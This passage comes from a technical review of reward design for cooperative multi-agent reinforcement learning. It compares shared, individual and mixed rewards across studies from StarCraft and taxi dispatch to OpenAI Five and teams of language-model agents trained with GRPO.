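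With the central learner, one agent often became competent while the other became "lazy" and contributed little. Independent learners suffered from what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. An agent could receive a reward for something its teammate had done out of sight, and then repeat whatever it had been doing itself at the time. The VDN agents did better than both, particularly when they shared network weights, knew their roles or could exchange information.

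In one of the games, two agents eat apples and lemons. An apple adds 10 points to the team's score if the first agent eats it and 1 point if the second does, and a lemon subtracts the same amounts. Lemons block the way to the apples, so the second agent should eat the lemons, losing 1 point for each, and leave the apples to the first. Rewarding each agent only for the points it scores itself would encourage the second agent to eat the apples and avoid the lemons.

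Sunehag and colleagues trained all of their agents on the team reward, so their experiments cannot show whether individual rewards would have done better or worse. The experiments do show that a team can fail with a correct shared reward, and that a different algorithm can fix the problem without changing the reward.

### PPO on StarCraft

Many researchers concluded from results like these that agents with a shared reward need an algorithm that estimates each agent's contribution. They tested such algorithms, including QMIX and COMA, on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles from a strategy game. Each agent controls one unit and sees only the area around that unit. All agents receive the same reward for damaging and killing enemies and for winning. Researchers usually report the percentage of battles won.

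Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, took the much simpler approach of training each agent on the team reward with PPO. Each agent used its own observations to estimate how well the team would do, without calculating its own contribution. The agents performed as well as or better than those trained with the leading specialised methods. Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found PPO similarly competitive on StarCraft and three other groups of games, with little tuning.

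Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that PPO works well when teammates keep changing as they learn. PPO limits how much a policy can change in one update, so each agent's teammates change gradually.

The difficulty of learning from a shared reward therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, and the long delays in the bar problem are a poor guide to how long current methods need. However, the largest of these StarCraft teams had 27 units, compared with 168 agents at the bar. The StarCraft reward also includes points for damage, so the agents get feedback throughout the battle. A team that learned only whether it had won would find learning much harder. Neither study gave units individual rewards, such as points for their own kills, so the results do not show that the shared reward was the better choice.

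### Taxi dispatch

Hoppe, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both kinds of reward on dispatching self-driving taxis. An operator receives trip requests and has to reject each one or assign it to a vehicle. The operator aims to maximize total profit, which is the fares minus the cost of driving. The simulation replays taxi trips from Manhattan.

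The setup has one agent for each possible pairing of a vehicle with a request, and each agent decides whether to accept. A matching step then assigns at most one vehicle to each request and at most one new request to each vehicle. The individual reward is the profit from the agent's own trip, while the shared reward is the whole fleet's profit, scaled down to keep training stable.

The individual profits add up to the fleet's profit, but each taxi's reward leaves out the losses it causes other taxis. A trip moves a taxi to another part of the city, and if several taxis are already waiting there, the new arrival may take customers from them.

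Hoppe and colleagues compared an existing method based on individual rewards with a new one. The new method starts with individual rewards and gradually switches to the shared reward, using a version of COMA to estimate each agent's contribution. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Zones | Vehicles | Change in average profit with the new method | p-value |
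|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | +0.5% | 0.05 |
| 11 | 6 | −0.2% | 0.52 |
| 11 | 18 | +0.2% | 0.22 |
| 11 | 24 | +1.9% | below 0.01 |
| 38 | 100 | +0.6% | below 0.01 |

The individual rewards distorted the operator's goal only slightly. The gain reached 6% on single days and was close to zero in two of the five settings. Hoppe and colleagues argue that even 1% is worth a lot of money to a taxi operator. With six vehicles, the taxis were rarely idle, so no method had much room to improve.

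The agents' decisions in the 24-vehicle setting suggest the cause. Agents with individual rewards turned down 16.4% of profitable trips to zones without a taxi and 20.2% of those to zones with more than two taxis, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The gap was 4.9 points with the new method and 6.4 points with a version that used only the shared reward. Agents avoided crowded zones more when the shared reward had more weight.

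The shared reward alone was very hard to learn from. Methods that used it worked reliably in the two settings with the fewest vehicles. With 18 or 24 vehicles, a third of their training runs failed, and the rest needed about ten times as much training as the individual-reward method. With 100 vehicles, they did not converge, even when they estimated each agent's contribution. With 18 vehicles, the successful runs earned 0.3% to 2.3% more than the new method, but with 24 they earned 1.2% to 3.5% less. These figures overstate how well the shared reward performed because they exclude the failed runs.

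The new method also differs from the older one in ways other than the reward. It trains four critic networks instead of two, and Hoppe and colleagues attribute part of its success to the more varied experience it learns from. The reward may therefore account for only part of the small gain in profit.

### Individual rewards that agents learn

Individual rewards can be learned instead of written by hand. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, gave each agent a small neural network that learned an extra reward from that agent's own observations. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The basic reward fell as the distances between agents and landmarks grew, and each collision subtracted one point.

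Akella compared these agents with two standard versions of PPO. In IPPO, each agent learns independently, and in MAPPO, a central critic uses information about the whole situation during training. Akella ran training three times for each method.

| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| IPPO | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Learned individual rewards | −24.20 | 0.888 |

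Akella concludes that tasks like this one need centralised training and that better individual rewards cannot replace it, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. IPPO and MAPPO used the same reward formula, so the 25-point gap between them must have another cause, such as the critic or the different learning rates. The learned rewards changed IPPO's result by only one point, which could easily be chance. Such a large gap also fits poorly with the StarCraft results, where independent PPO matched methods with centralised training.

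MAPPO earned by far the highest reward but covered the fewest landmarks, which is even harder to explain. If the true objective is to cover landmarks, one would expect this pattern from a misspecified reward. Akella argues instead that the MAPPO agents found positions that kept the total distance low, but does not report the distances separately.

The reward figures also have problems. A reward made up only of distance and collision penalties cannot be above zero, so MAPPO's 1.92 must include the bonuses that Akella added for approaching and covering landmarks. According to the description of the experiment, all three methods received these bonuses, but the list of settings includes them only for MAPPO and IPPO. On average, no method covered even one of the three landmarks. The study is weak evidence against individual rewards and equally weak evidence that the team reward was wrong.

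### Which tasks suited which reward

| Task | Reward that did better | What went wrong with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a night at the bar | Shared | Wrong incentive: agents ignored the crowding they caused |
| Robot soccer | Shared | Wrong incentive: defending earned nothing |
| Foraging | Individual | Poor learning: robots got credit for teammates' deliveries |
| Nine-cell worlds with a random agent | Individual | Poor learning: the random agent's results hid the effect of each action |
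| Dispatching 100 taxis | Individual, compared with the shared reward alone | Failure to learn: training did not converge |

The individual rewards failed where an agent's choice had a large effect on its teammates and the agent's reward didn't account for it. They worked well in foraging, where the effect was small. Taxi dispatch lies in between, since most of a trip's value is its fare, and ignoring the other taxis cost the operator at most 2% on average.

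None of the shared rewards in the table failed because of a wrong incentive, but these experiments were unlikely to reveal such a failure. The researchers judged each team by its total reward or by something very close to it, such as the number of objects delivered. The StarCraft studies measured victories separately from the reward, but they had no individual rewards for comparison.

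## Experiments that mix shared and individual rewards

Hoppe and colleagues trained taxis first on their own profits and then gradually shifted to the whole fleet's. Other researchers mix the two kinds of reward for the same reason: as Wang and colleagues point out, a shared reward is especially noisy early in training, when agents act more or less at random. The individual term is meant to teach basic skills, and the team term is meant to keep the agents working towards the common goal.

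### Choosing the weight

Suppose each of the two robots at the heavy door receives a reward of w times the team's deliveries plus 1 − w times its own. If its partner carries, a robot earns 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w for carrying and 3w for holding the door, so holding earns more when w is above 1/2. If its partner holds the door, carrying earns 3 and holding earns nothing, whatever the value of w. Any w above 1/2 therefore gives the same two equilibria as the shared reward.

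The mixture also works at the lighter door, where two carriers make two deliveries each. Carrying alongside another carrier earns 2 + 2w, which is always more than the 3w for holding the door, so both robots carry, as they should. The fixed bonus of 2.5 for holding the door failed here.

But the limit of 1/2 applies only to the original door. Suppose a carrier makes 2.25 deliveries instead of 3 when the other robot holds the door. Holding the door still gains the team a quarter of a delivery, but the robot holding it loses one of its own, so w now has to be above 0.8. With w set to 0.7, one robot would hold the original door, but both would carry at this one. The limit also depends on whether the designer uses the team's total or its average per robot. Using the average raises the limit at the original door from 1/2 to 2/3.

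### Packet routing

*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) compared shared, individual and mixed rewards for routers in a computer network. Each router decides how to split its traffic among the available paths. The goal is to keep utilisation (the share of a link's capacity in use) low on the busiest link, which leaves room for sudden bursts of traffic.

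- The global reward is 1 minus the highest utilisation in the whole network.
- The direct local reward is 1 minus the highest utilisation among the links attached to the router.
- The basin local reward is 1 minus the highest utilisation among all the links that the router can send traffic over, including distant ones.
- The two mixed rewards add the global reward to one of the local rewards, with equal weight.
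- The two adaptive rewards do the same, but the local term's weight shrinks during training.

The simplest of the three networks had six routers and nine links. Mao and colleagues trained ten times with each reward on each network. The table lists how many of the ten runs converged, followed by the average utilisation of the busiest link, where lower is better.

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
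|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 3 runs, 0.767 | 3 runs, 0.733 | 1 run, 0.800 |
| Direct local | 5 runs, 0.800 | 4 runs, 0.725 | 3 runs, 0.750 |
| Basin local | 5 runs, 0.740 | 5 runs, 0.620 | 2 runs, 0.700 |
| Direct mixed | 6 runs, 0.767 | 5 runs, 0.640 | 5 runs, 0.720 |
| Basin mixed | 8 runs, 0.750 | 9 runs, 0.678 | 3 runs, 0.733 |
| Direct adaptive | 7 runs, 0.700 | 7 runs, 0.671 | 6 runs, 0.733 |
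| Basin adaptive | 9 runs, 0.729 | 9 runs, 0.725 | 5 runs, 0.650 |

The global reward converged least often on every network, although it expresses the goal exactly. The mixed and adaptive rewards converged at least as often as either local reward. The utilisation figures are less clear. On the moderate network, the basin local reward did better on its own than in any mixture. The averages also appear to cover only the runs that converged. If so, the global reward's 0.800 on the complex network comes from a single run. Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

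They blame lazy agents for the global reward's poor results and selfish agents for the local rewards' poor results. They argue that lazy agents also mislead diligent ones, because a diligent agent may get a low reward for a good action when lazy agents have made the whole network worse. This is plausible, but convergence rates cannot confirm it, because the global reward could also have failed by being too noisy, without any router being lazy.

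The direct local reward had a more specific fault on the simplest network, where it left out two links that the nearest router could send traffic over but was not directly connected to. In most of the failed runs with this reward, one of those links was the busiest or least busy. Measuring speed only near the merge in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation is a similar error. Adding the global reward took the missing links into account, so the mixture may have helped partly by correcting the individual reward.

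Mao and colleagues recommend the plain sum rather than the adaptive rewards, even though the adaptive rewards did better overall. The learning algorithm stores and reuses past experiences, and each stored reward reflects the weight at the time, so the same action in the same situation can appear in the memory with different rewards. This made the adaptive rewards sensitive to the size of the memory and the speed at which the weight fell. The plain sum didn't need this tuning, probably because both of its terms measure utilisation on the same scale. Delivery times and energy costs are measured on different scales, so a designer who wants to combine them has no such obvious starting point.

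### OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a much larger system with a mixed reward. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Five copies of one neural network controlled its heroes. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

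The goal was to win, but the designers also used their knowledge of the game to choose 20 other outcomes to reward. Every hero got 5 points for a win and 2.25 to 4.5 points when the team destroyed a tower. Other rewards went only to the hero responsible, such as 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collected and −1 for dying. The designers deducted 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero to correct for double counting, because the kill also brought gold and experience that were already heavily rewarded.

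A weight called team spirit, τ, determined how much the heroes shared these points:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes. For example, 100 units of gold earn 0.6 points. With τ = 0, the hero that collects the gold gets all of them. With τ = 0.3, it gets 0.456 and each teammate gets 0.036. With τ = 1, all five get 0.12.

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, so that each hero would act for the team. They started at 0.3 because a lower value made the learning signal less noisy and helped the heroes learn to fight individually. They raised τ to 1 during the ten-month main training run.

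OpenAI later trained a second system from scratch, called Rerun, and began raising its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 on the 13th day. They had planned to go on to 1.0, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level first. It eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, so a team spirit of 1.0 wasn't necessary to play at that level. But Rerun also had the final version of the game and the network from the start, while OpenAI Five had gone through more than twenty major changes, so the result doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0.

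Berner and colleagues tested the team spirit weight directly only in small runs that covered early training. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. A team spirit of 0 was best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 reached scores of 150 and 175 fastest. This supports starting with a low weight and then raising it. They expected 1.0 to be best later in training, but that remained a hypothesis.

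An accident during Rerun is weaker evidence that the schedule mattered. The agents began to use a valuable item that a hero drops when it dies, and their reward and skill fell. The item had not caused this drop in the main run, where the designers introduced it after raising team spirit to 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that, at a lower team spirit, the item made each hero's reward too variable to predict. Since reward and skill fell together, this looks like a failure to learn rather than reward hacking.

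In another small experiment, the agents learned only from winning and losing. They reached a score of 155, well above the hand-written program's, but needed far more training than agents with the full reward. The win-or-lose reward is much easier to write and matches the goal exactly. The 20 extra outcomes and the team-spirit weight made learning faster but gave the designers many more numbers to choose. One of these, a penalty for leaving an assigned part of the map, brought little benefit when the designers tested it separately.

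The full reward also differed slightly from the goal. While looking into a failed software change, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros. The modified system beat the original in about 55% of games but scored about the same on that reward. Berner and colleagues believe training had not found this improvement because it barely changed the reward.

### Agents with preferences of their own

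In these systems, the individual rewards were meant to help the team. *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone, 2020) considers agents that also have their own preferences about how to do a shared task. Each agent learns from a weighted sum of its preference and the task reward. Durugkar and colleagues prove that such agents can reach an equilibrium with the highest possible task reward, even if their preferences do not fully match the task.

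This can happen in the heavy door example. Suppose robot 1's reward gives a weight of 0.8 to the team's deliveries and 0.2 to a preference reward of two points whenever it holds the door. If robot 2 carries, robot 1 earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 for holding and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for carrying. If robot 2 holds, robot 1 earns 0.4 for holding and 2.4 for carrying. Both original equilibria remain, and the team still makes three deliveries in each.

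The preference can even help the robots coordinate. With the shared reward alone, a robot does better by holding the door only if its partner carries more than 75% of the time. Robot 1's preference lowers this threshold to 62.5%, so if both robots start to carry more often, robot 1 is likely to be the first to switch to holding, which leaves robot 2 to carry. The preference has to be mild, though, because if both robots got more than 12 preference points for holding, each would hold the door regardless of what the other did, and they would deliver nothing.

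*Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes mixing shared and individual rewards as the simplest way to balance selfish and social behaviour. Its example is driving, where each car has its own destination but must not endanger the others.

### Sharing rewards in smaller groups

A designer can also adjust how much agents share rewards by changing who shares with whom. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) divided agents into teams and gave each agent its team's average reward. Rewards are individual if each agent is its own team, and fully shared if all agents are on one team.

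The experiment used Cleanup, a game with an orchard and a river. Agents get a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if an agent keeps the river clean, which earns no points. Six agents with individual rewards mostly stayed in the orchard, so few apples grew. A single team of six did much better, but two teams of three and three teams of two did better still.

In the single team, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples. With smaller teams, two usually cleaned and four picked, which produced more apples overall. When the agents were in pairs, one pair could therefore free-ride on the work of the other two pairs.

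Radke and colleagues measured success by the total reward of all six agents. The single team's reward was one sixth of that total, so maximizing one also maximized the other. The smaller teams' rewards were less accurate because they gave teams some incentive to exploit each other, but they led to a higher total, apparently because the agents learned a better division of labour from them.

The prisoner's dilemma is a simpler test of what agents gain by sharing rewards. In each round, 30 agents met in pairs, and an agent could give up 1 point to give its partner b points. If the partner is a teammate, their combined gain is b − 1, and Radke and colleagues count half of that for each. If not, the agent loses 1. Cooperating therefore has a higher expected reward than defecting when the chance of meeting a teammate is above 2/(b + 1).

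For b = 5, the threshold is one in three. With five teams of six, agents met a teammate only one time in five, so by this calculation they should have defected. Instead, they learned to cooperate with both teammates and outsiders. With b = 2, they cooperated only with teammates. Agents could see which team a partner belonged to but not which agent it was. Members who defected could therefore lead outsiders to defect against their whole team, which may explain the wider cooperation when b was 5.

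Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, suggest why small teams have an advantage. In their simplest example, visiting one place releases a reward at another. An agent alone gets nothing at the first place, so it may not learn to go there. If a teammate is at the second place, the agent immediately gets a share of the reward. More teammates make this more likely, but they also make it harder for an agent to tell which rewards its own actions caused.

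In a version with two extra places that gave no reward, single agents earned 25.2% of the highest possible reward and pairs earned 66.5%. Larger teams brought diminishing returns. In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best. In a team of six, three agents cleaned the river, but two of them worked on the same stretch. Teams of two to four also did best in a survival game where agents had to gather food and water.

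Radke and colleagues support this with a proof that the average reward varies less as the team grows. That alone is a weak argument, since multiplying the average by the number of agents would restore the variation. But rescaling would not solve the problem that each agent in a larger team causes a smaller share of the variation, as in the warehouse with separate aisles.

The 2023 Cleanup results have another possible cause. Each team had a same-sized map to itself, so a larger team had to share the available apples among more agents. Its average reward could fall even if every agent behaved perfectly. The 2022 comparison is stronger on this point because all of its groupings had six agents on the map.

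### The work of specifying a mixture

None of these researchers measured how long it took to write the rewards or how many mistakes the designers made. A mixture requires at least one more design choice than a team reward alone. This can add little work if the team reward is the average of the individual ones, as in Cleanup, because the designer writes one scoring rule and then decides how widely to share the points. In packet routing, the designers had to decide which links each router's own reward should cover, and their first choice left out two links that mattered.

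Recent methods learn some of the weights during training. They address tasks with several objectives, such as speed and low energy use, and learn how much weight each agent should give each objective, rather than how to weigh an agent's own reward against the team's. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose a position on a line, and the team does best when they stand a certain distance apart, centred on zero. One guiding reward draws agents towards +1 and the other towards −1. If both agents use the same weights, the best choice of weights gives a team return of −1.5625. Suitable weights for each agent raise the return to −1.5, but if the agents swap these weights, learning ends at −1.75, so a designer who uses different weights must also match them to the right agents.

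*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that adjusts each agent's weights by estimating how changing them would affect the team's result after learning. The designer does not have to set each agent's weights but still has to set the weights that define the team's goal.

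## Experiments with teams of language models

The agents described so far chose among a handful of actions. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a single attempt at a problem can take thousands of tokens. Judging each token separately would be very difficult, so researchers usually judge the whole attempt.

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times and each attempt gets a score. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

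With a shared reward, the algorithm compares teams in the same way:

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group),

where R is one team's reward. Every token that any member wrote gets the team's advantage A. Suppose eight teams attempt a problem and two succeed, scoring 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for the successful teams and −0.58 for the rest. A useless message in a successful team also gets 1.73. Over many problems, habits that are equally common in successful and failed teams should cancel out, but any one update still contains the noise of the teammates' choices.

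### Pooling numbers and searching rooms

*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train teams of four agents with either a shared or an individual reward. The agents were copies of one small model, with no leader or assigned roles. They worked at the same time and could send each other messages but could not see each other's reasoning.

In the first task, each of four agents receives a private number between 1 and 99. The team succeeds if at least one agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Sorting is easy, but no agent can do it until the other three have sent it their numbers.

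In the second task, each agent explores its own copy of a tree of rooms. Every junction has three doors leading deeper, and junctions are ten moves apart. One of the 27 rooms at the far ends is the exit. A complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than an agent can make within its limit of 8,192 tokens. The team succeeds as soon as one agent reaches the exit. Agents can save time by announcing which branch they are taking and reporting dead ends.

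The shared reward depended on whether the team succeeded. The individual reward went only to an agent that submitted a correct list or reached the exit itself. The table shows how often teams succeeded on 32 new problems.

| Training | Pooling numbers | Searching rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| Shared reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% | 90.6% |
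| Imitation of the team's own successes | 34.9% | Not tested |
| Shared reward, no messages | Not tested | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four | Not tested | 80.2% |

The two rewards differed by 81 percentage points on the numbers and by a statistically insignificant single point on the rooms.

### Why agents kept their numbers to themselves

An agent that sends its number helps its teammates complete their lists but not its own. With the individual reward, more and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent them. Late in training, 74% of the teams that failed had at least one agent that sent no messages.

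The group comparison probably made this worse. Under the individual reward, the algorithm compared each agent with all 32 agents working on the problem, including its own teammates. Suppose only one of the 32 submits a correct list. Ignoring the token penalty, that agent gets an advantage of about 5.6 and each of the others gets −0.18. The three teammates whose messages made the correct list possible get the same negative advantage as agents in teams that failed. Under the shared reward, all four would get a positive advantage.

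Jha and colleagues found that, late in training, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. However, the silent agents' teams succeeded less often. Silence may not have caused the whole difference, because agents were more likely to stay silent if a teammate's message interrupted their first turn, and those agents already had one of the numbers they needed.

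The agents do not seem to have reasoned their way to this behaviour. The prompt was the same for both rewards, so even agents training on the individual reward read that the team shared its reward. In their written reasoning late in training, the silent agents mentioned rewards or credit in about 1% of turns and planned to send the number in 47%.

The agents' incentives were a large part of the reason the average individual reward rose only from 0.007 to 0.018, although the small increase looks like a failure to learn. As with the divided reward in the bar problem, each agent did better by leaving the sharing to others, but all of them did badly when they all did this.

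With the shared reward, about half of the teams also had a silent member at first. But early in training, teams in which every agent sent its number once to everybody succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages about the same problem. Training reinforced sending to everybody, and about 80% of teams did so by the end. Most of the remaining failures were copying errors by agents that had received all four numbers.

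### Why the room search was different

Jha and colleagues explain the result on the rooms by noting that any agent can reach the exit alone and that reports from teammates help it do so. This gives an agent a good reason to read messages but a weaker reason to send them, because only the first agent to reach the exit gets the individual reward, and a helpful report might let a teammate win.

The agents' starting point is another possible explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the agents in the room search had imitated scripted explorers that announced their branches and reported dead ends. They already succeeded 84.9% of the time, and either reward added only about five percentage points. The agents in the number task started without demonstrations and had to learn to share. The room search therefore shows that an individual reward did not undo cooperation that agents had copied, but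 it does not show that this reward could have taught them to cooperate. Jha and colleagues did not test the individual reward without demonstrations. With the shared reward and no demonstrations, agents succeeded only 13.5% of the time.

The researchers conclude that a shared reward is useful when the designer doesn't know in advance whether agents will depend on each other's information. The results fit this advice, but they come from two artificial tasks, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and one training run per condition. Each trained model was tested six times, which shows how much that model's results vary but not how much results vary between training runs. A gap of 81 points would probably appear again if the training were repeated, but which reward did better on the room search might change.

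The shared reward's advantage on the number task also shrank when the researchers added agents without further training. It was 55 points with eight agents and 18 with twelve, and every method did poorly with sixteen. Larger teams need much more reliable communication. If each number reaches a given teammate 90% of the time, that teammate has a 73% chance of collecting all the others' numbers in a team of four, but only a 21% chance in a team of sixteen.

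### Best outcome, sum or average

The shared reward in this experiment was itself the product of several decisions. Its formula is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × c),

where S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, and c is the share of the team's token allowance that the agents used. A team that succeeds with half of its allowance gets 0.875. One that succeeds with all of it gets 0.75, and a team that fails gets 0.

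Jha and colleagues penalize token use to discourage redundant messages, but only when the team succeeds, because otherwise a failing team could improve its reward by giving up early. Before training, teams solved 1.6% of the number problems, so if all problems were equally hard, all eight teams in a group would fail about 88% of the time. If the penalty also applied to failures, rewards in these groups would differ only by token use. Because each team is compared with the others in its group, the team that gave up soonest would get the highest advantage, and the agents would have learned mainly to quit.

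The same effect occurs among successful teams. If all eight succeed, their rewards differ only through c, and the advantage becomes

A = −(c − average c) / (standard deviation of c).

The weight of 0.25 cancels out in such groups, so a weight of 0.01 would push the agents towards brevity just as hard. The weight matters only in groups that contain both successes and failures, where it keeps any success worth more than any failure. Lowering it to make brevity less important may therefore have little effect once the team succeeds most of the time.

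The designers also had to combine four agents' results into a single reward. They used the best of the four results, so that extra agents raise the reward only if they help the team succeed. They rejected the sum, which they say Avalon-M1 uses, because it gives a larger team a higher reward simply for being larger. They rejected the average because it rises with every agent that gets the right answer, so it would push the agents to work alone first and then debate until they agreed.

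These reasons are sensible, but the experiments did not compare the best outcome with a sum or an average. In teams of four, the sum and the average would have led to the same training, because the sum is always four times the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor, so the choice was between the best outcome and either of these.

Rewarding a team for its best outcome suits the room search, because an agent that reaches the exit knows it has succeeded. It suits the number task less well. A team gets the full reward for success if one agent submits the right list and three submit wrong ones, but a user who received all four would not know which to trust. If the true objective is one reliable answer, the reward does not account for choosing the right list.

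### Rewarding agreement

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, tried team rewards that depend on how many agents are right. Four small language models answered a multiple-choice science question in turn, each seeing the earlier agents' reasoning and answers. The team reward was

r = α × (individual correctness) + (1 − α) × (correct consensus).

Individual correctness is the share of agents with the right answer. All four agents get the same number, so it is a shared reward despite its name. Correct consensus is the share of agents who chose the most common answer if that answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. The table compares these with the best-outcome reward from the number task, without the penalty for tokens. In the table, the right answer is A.

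| The four answers | Best outcome | Individual correctness | Correct consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, A, D | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A, A, B, D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, D, D, D | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Rewards for individual correctness and for correct consensus differ only when right answers are outvoted or tied. A consensus reward therefore gives a lone correct agent no credit until it persuades others, whereas a reward for the best outcome gives the team full credit if even one agent is correct.

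Deshmukh and colleagues asked whether agents learn faster when each gets its own credit. Their method, COSAC, uses a batch of attempts to estimate how much each agent's answer adds to the team reward. It also counts an agent's influence on the agents that answer later. On one question where the correct answer was A, the four agents answered A, D, D and A. Under shared credit, each agent got −0.016, which gave them almost no information about whether their own answers were right. COSAC gave the two correct agents 0.040 and 0.138, and the other two −0.109 each.

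The next table shows the average team reward over the whole of training, so a higher number means that the agents learned faster.

| Team reward | Same credit for all | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus (α = 0) | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.689 | 0.747 |
| Individual correctness (α = 1) | 0.738 | 0.757 |

Separate credit helped most when the reward included consensus. When the reward was based only on individual correctness, the agents with common credit ended training with a slightly higher reward (0.922 against 0.903), but the difference was within the margin of error.

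The rows do not show which team reward is best because each uses a different measure of success. Correct consensus can never be higher than individual correctness for the same answers, so lower numbers in the first row are expected. Whichever reward they trained on, agents also received a prompt to think independently and not copy their teammates.

Deshmukh and colleagues used only ten questions, chosen because the agents disagreed at first and had room to improve. They trained a team on one question 25 times over and measured its reward on that same question. The results therefore measure how quickly agents settle on the answer to a familiar question, not whether they become better at science.

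In a second experiment, four models planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised a short program, and the team reward was the share of tests the program passed. COSAC cut the average shortfall from a perfect score by 61%. One of the ten programming tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. COSAC used a learning rate four times as high to make up for its smaller credit values.

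Estimating credit can require many scored attempts. One rival method, C3, changes an earlier agent's action, replays the later agents' work, and has to score each replay. With roughly the same number of scored attempts, it learned more slowly than common credit on the science questions. C3 also judges single messages, which teams needed to get right in the number task. Zhang's survey found no other method that explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

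### When agents are active at different times

The group comparison can affect agents unequally even if they all get the same reward. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which some agents take part in only some attempts. In one team, a verifier decides whether a question needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and a third agent writes the answer.

Suppose the team attempts a question five times. It answers correctly in all three attempts without a search and in one of the two with a search. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the search agent's advantage is (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5 after its success and (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2 after its failure. Training therefore discourages the search agent's outputs more than it reinforces them, even though the agent may have searched as well as it could.

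Feng and colleagues instead compare each agent only with the attempts in which it was active. The search agent's own average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so its advantages become +1 and −1. The verifier can still learn that calling for a search was a bad idea, because it took part in all five attempts.

They show that comparing every agent with the whole group multiplies the typical squared size of an agent's update by about

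(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of the reward when agent k is active, and μ and σ are those of the whole group. In the example, this is (0.25 + 0.09)/0.16, or about 2.1. Larger mismatches can produce sudden jumps in training.

The clearest failure occurred in a team of three separate models with 7 billion parameters each. With the ordinary comparison, the team learned to stop calling the search agent, and its average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 28.0%. With the separate comparison, average accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 42.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. Both teams had the same reward, which favoured right answers, so the error lay in how the algorithm scaled it.

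That one team also accounts for most of the reported benefit. Across the four search settings, accuracy was 15.2% higher in relative terms with the separate comparison, but only about 5% higher if the team that stopped searching is excluded. In mathematics, where a solver worked with a verifier, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

### Lazy agents in a dialogue

An agent can also take part in every attempt and still contribute very little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, an existing system for solving mathematics problems. Two agents take turns, one planning and checking progress and the other doing the reasoning. The system gives every turn the same advantage, based on whether the final answer is right.

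During training, the reasoning agent began to send blank replies or repeat what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues hid that agent's message from the model and checked how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. On a standard set of 500 problems, accuracy fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%.

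This surprised the researchers because the agents act in turn, so a blank reply makes the next agent's work harder, which should discourage laziness. They trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the dialogue. If a two-turn and a four-turn dialogue both succeed, each turn gets a weight of one half in the first and one quarter in the second. Training therefore reinforces the shorter dialogue more strongly, and dialogues with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training.

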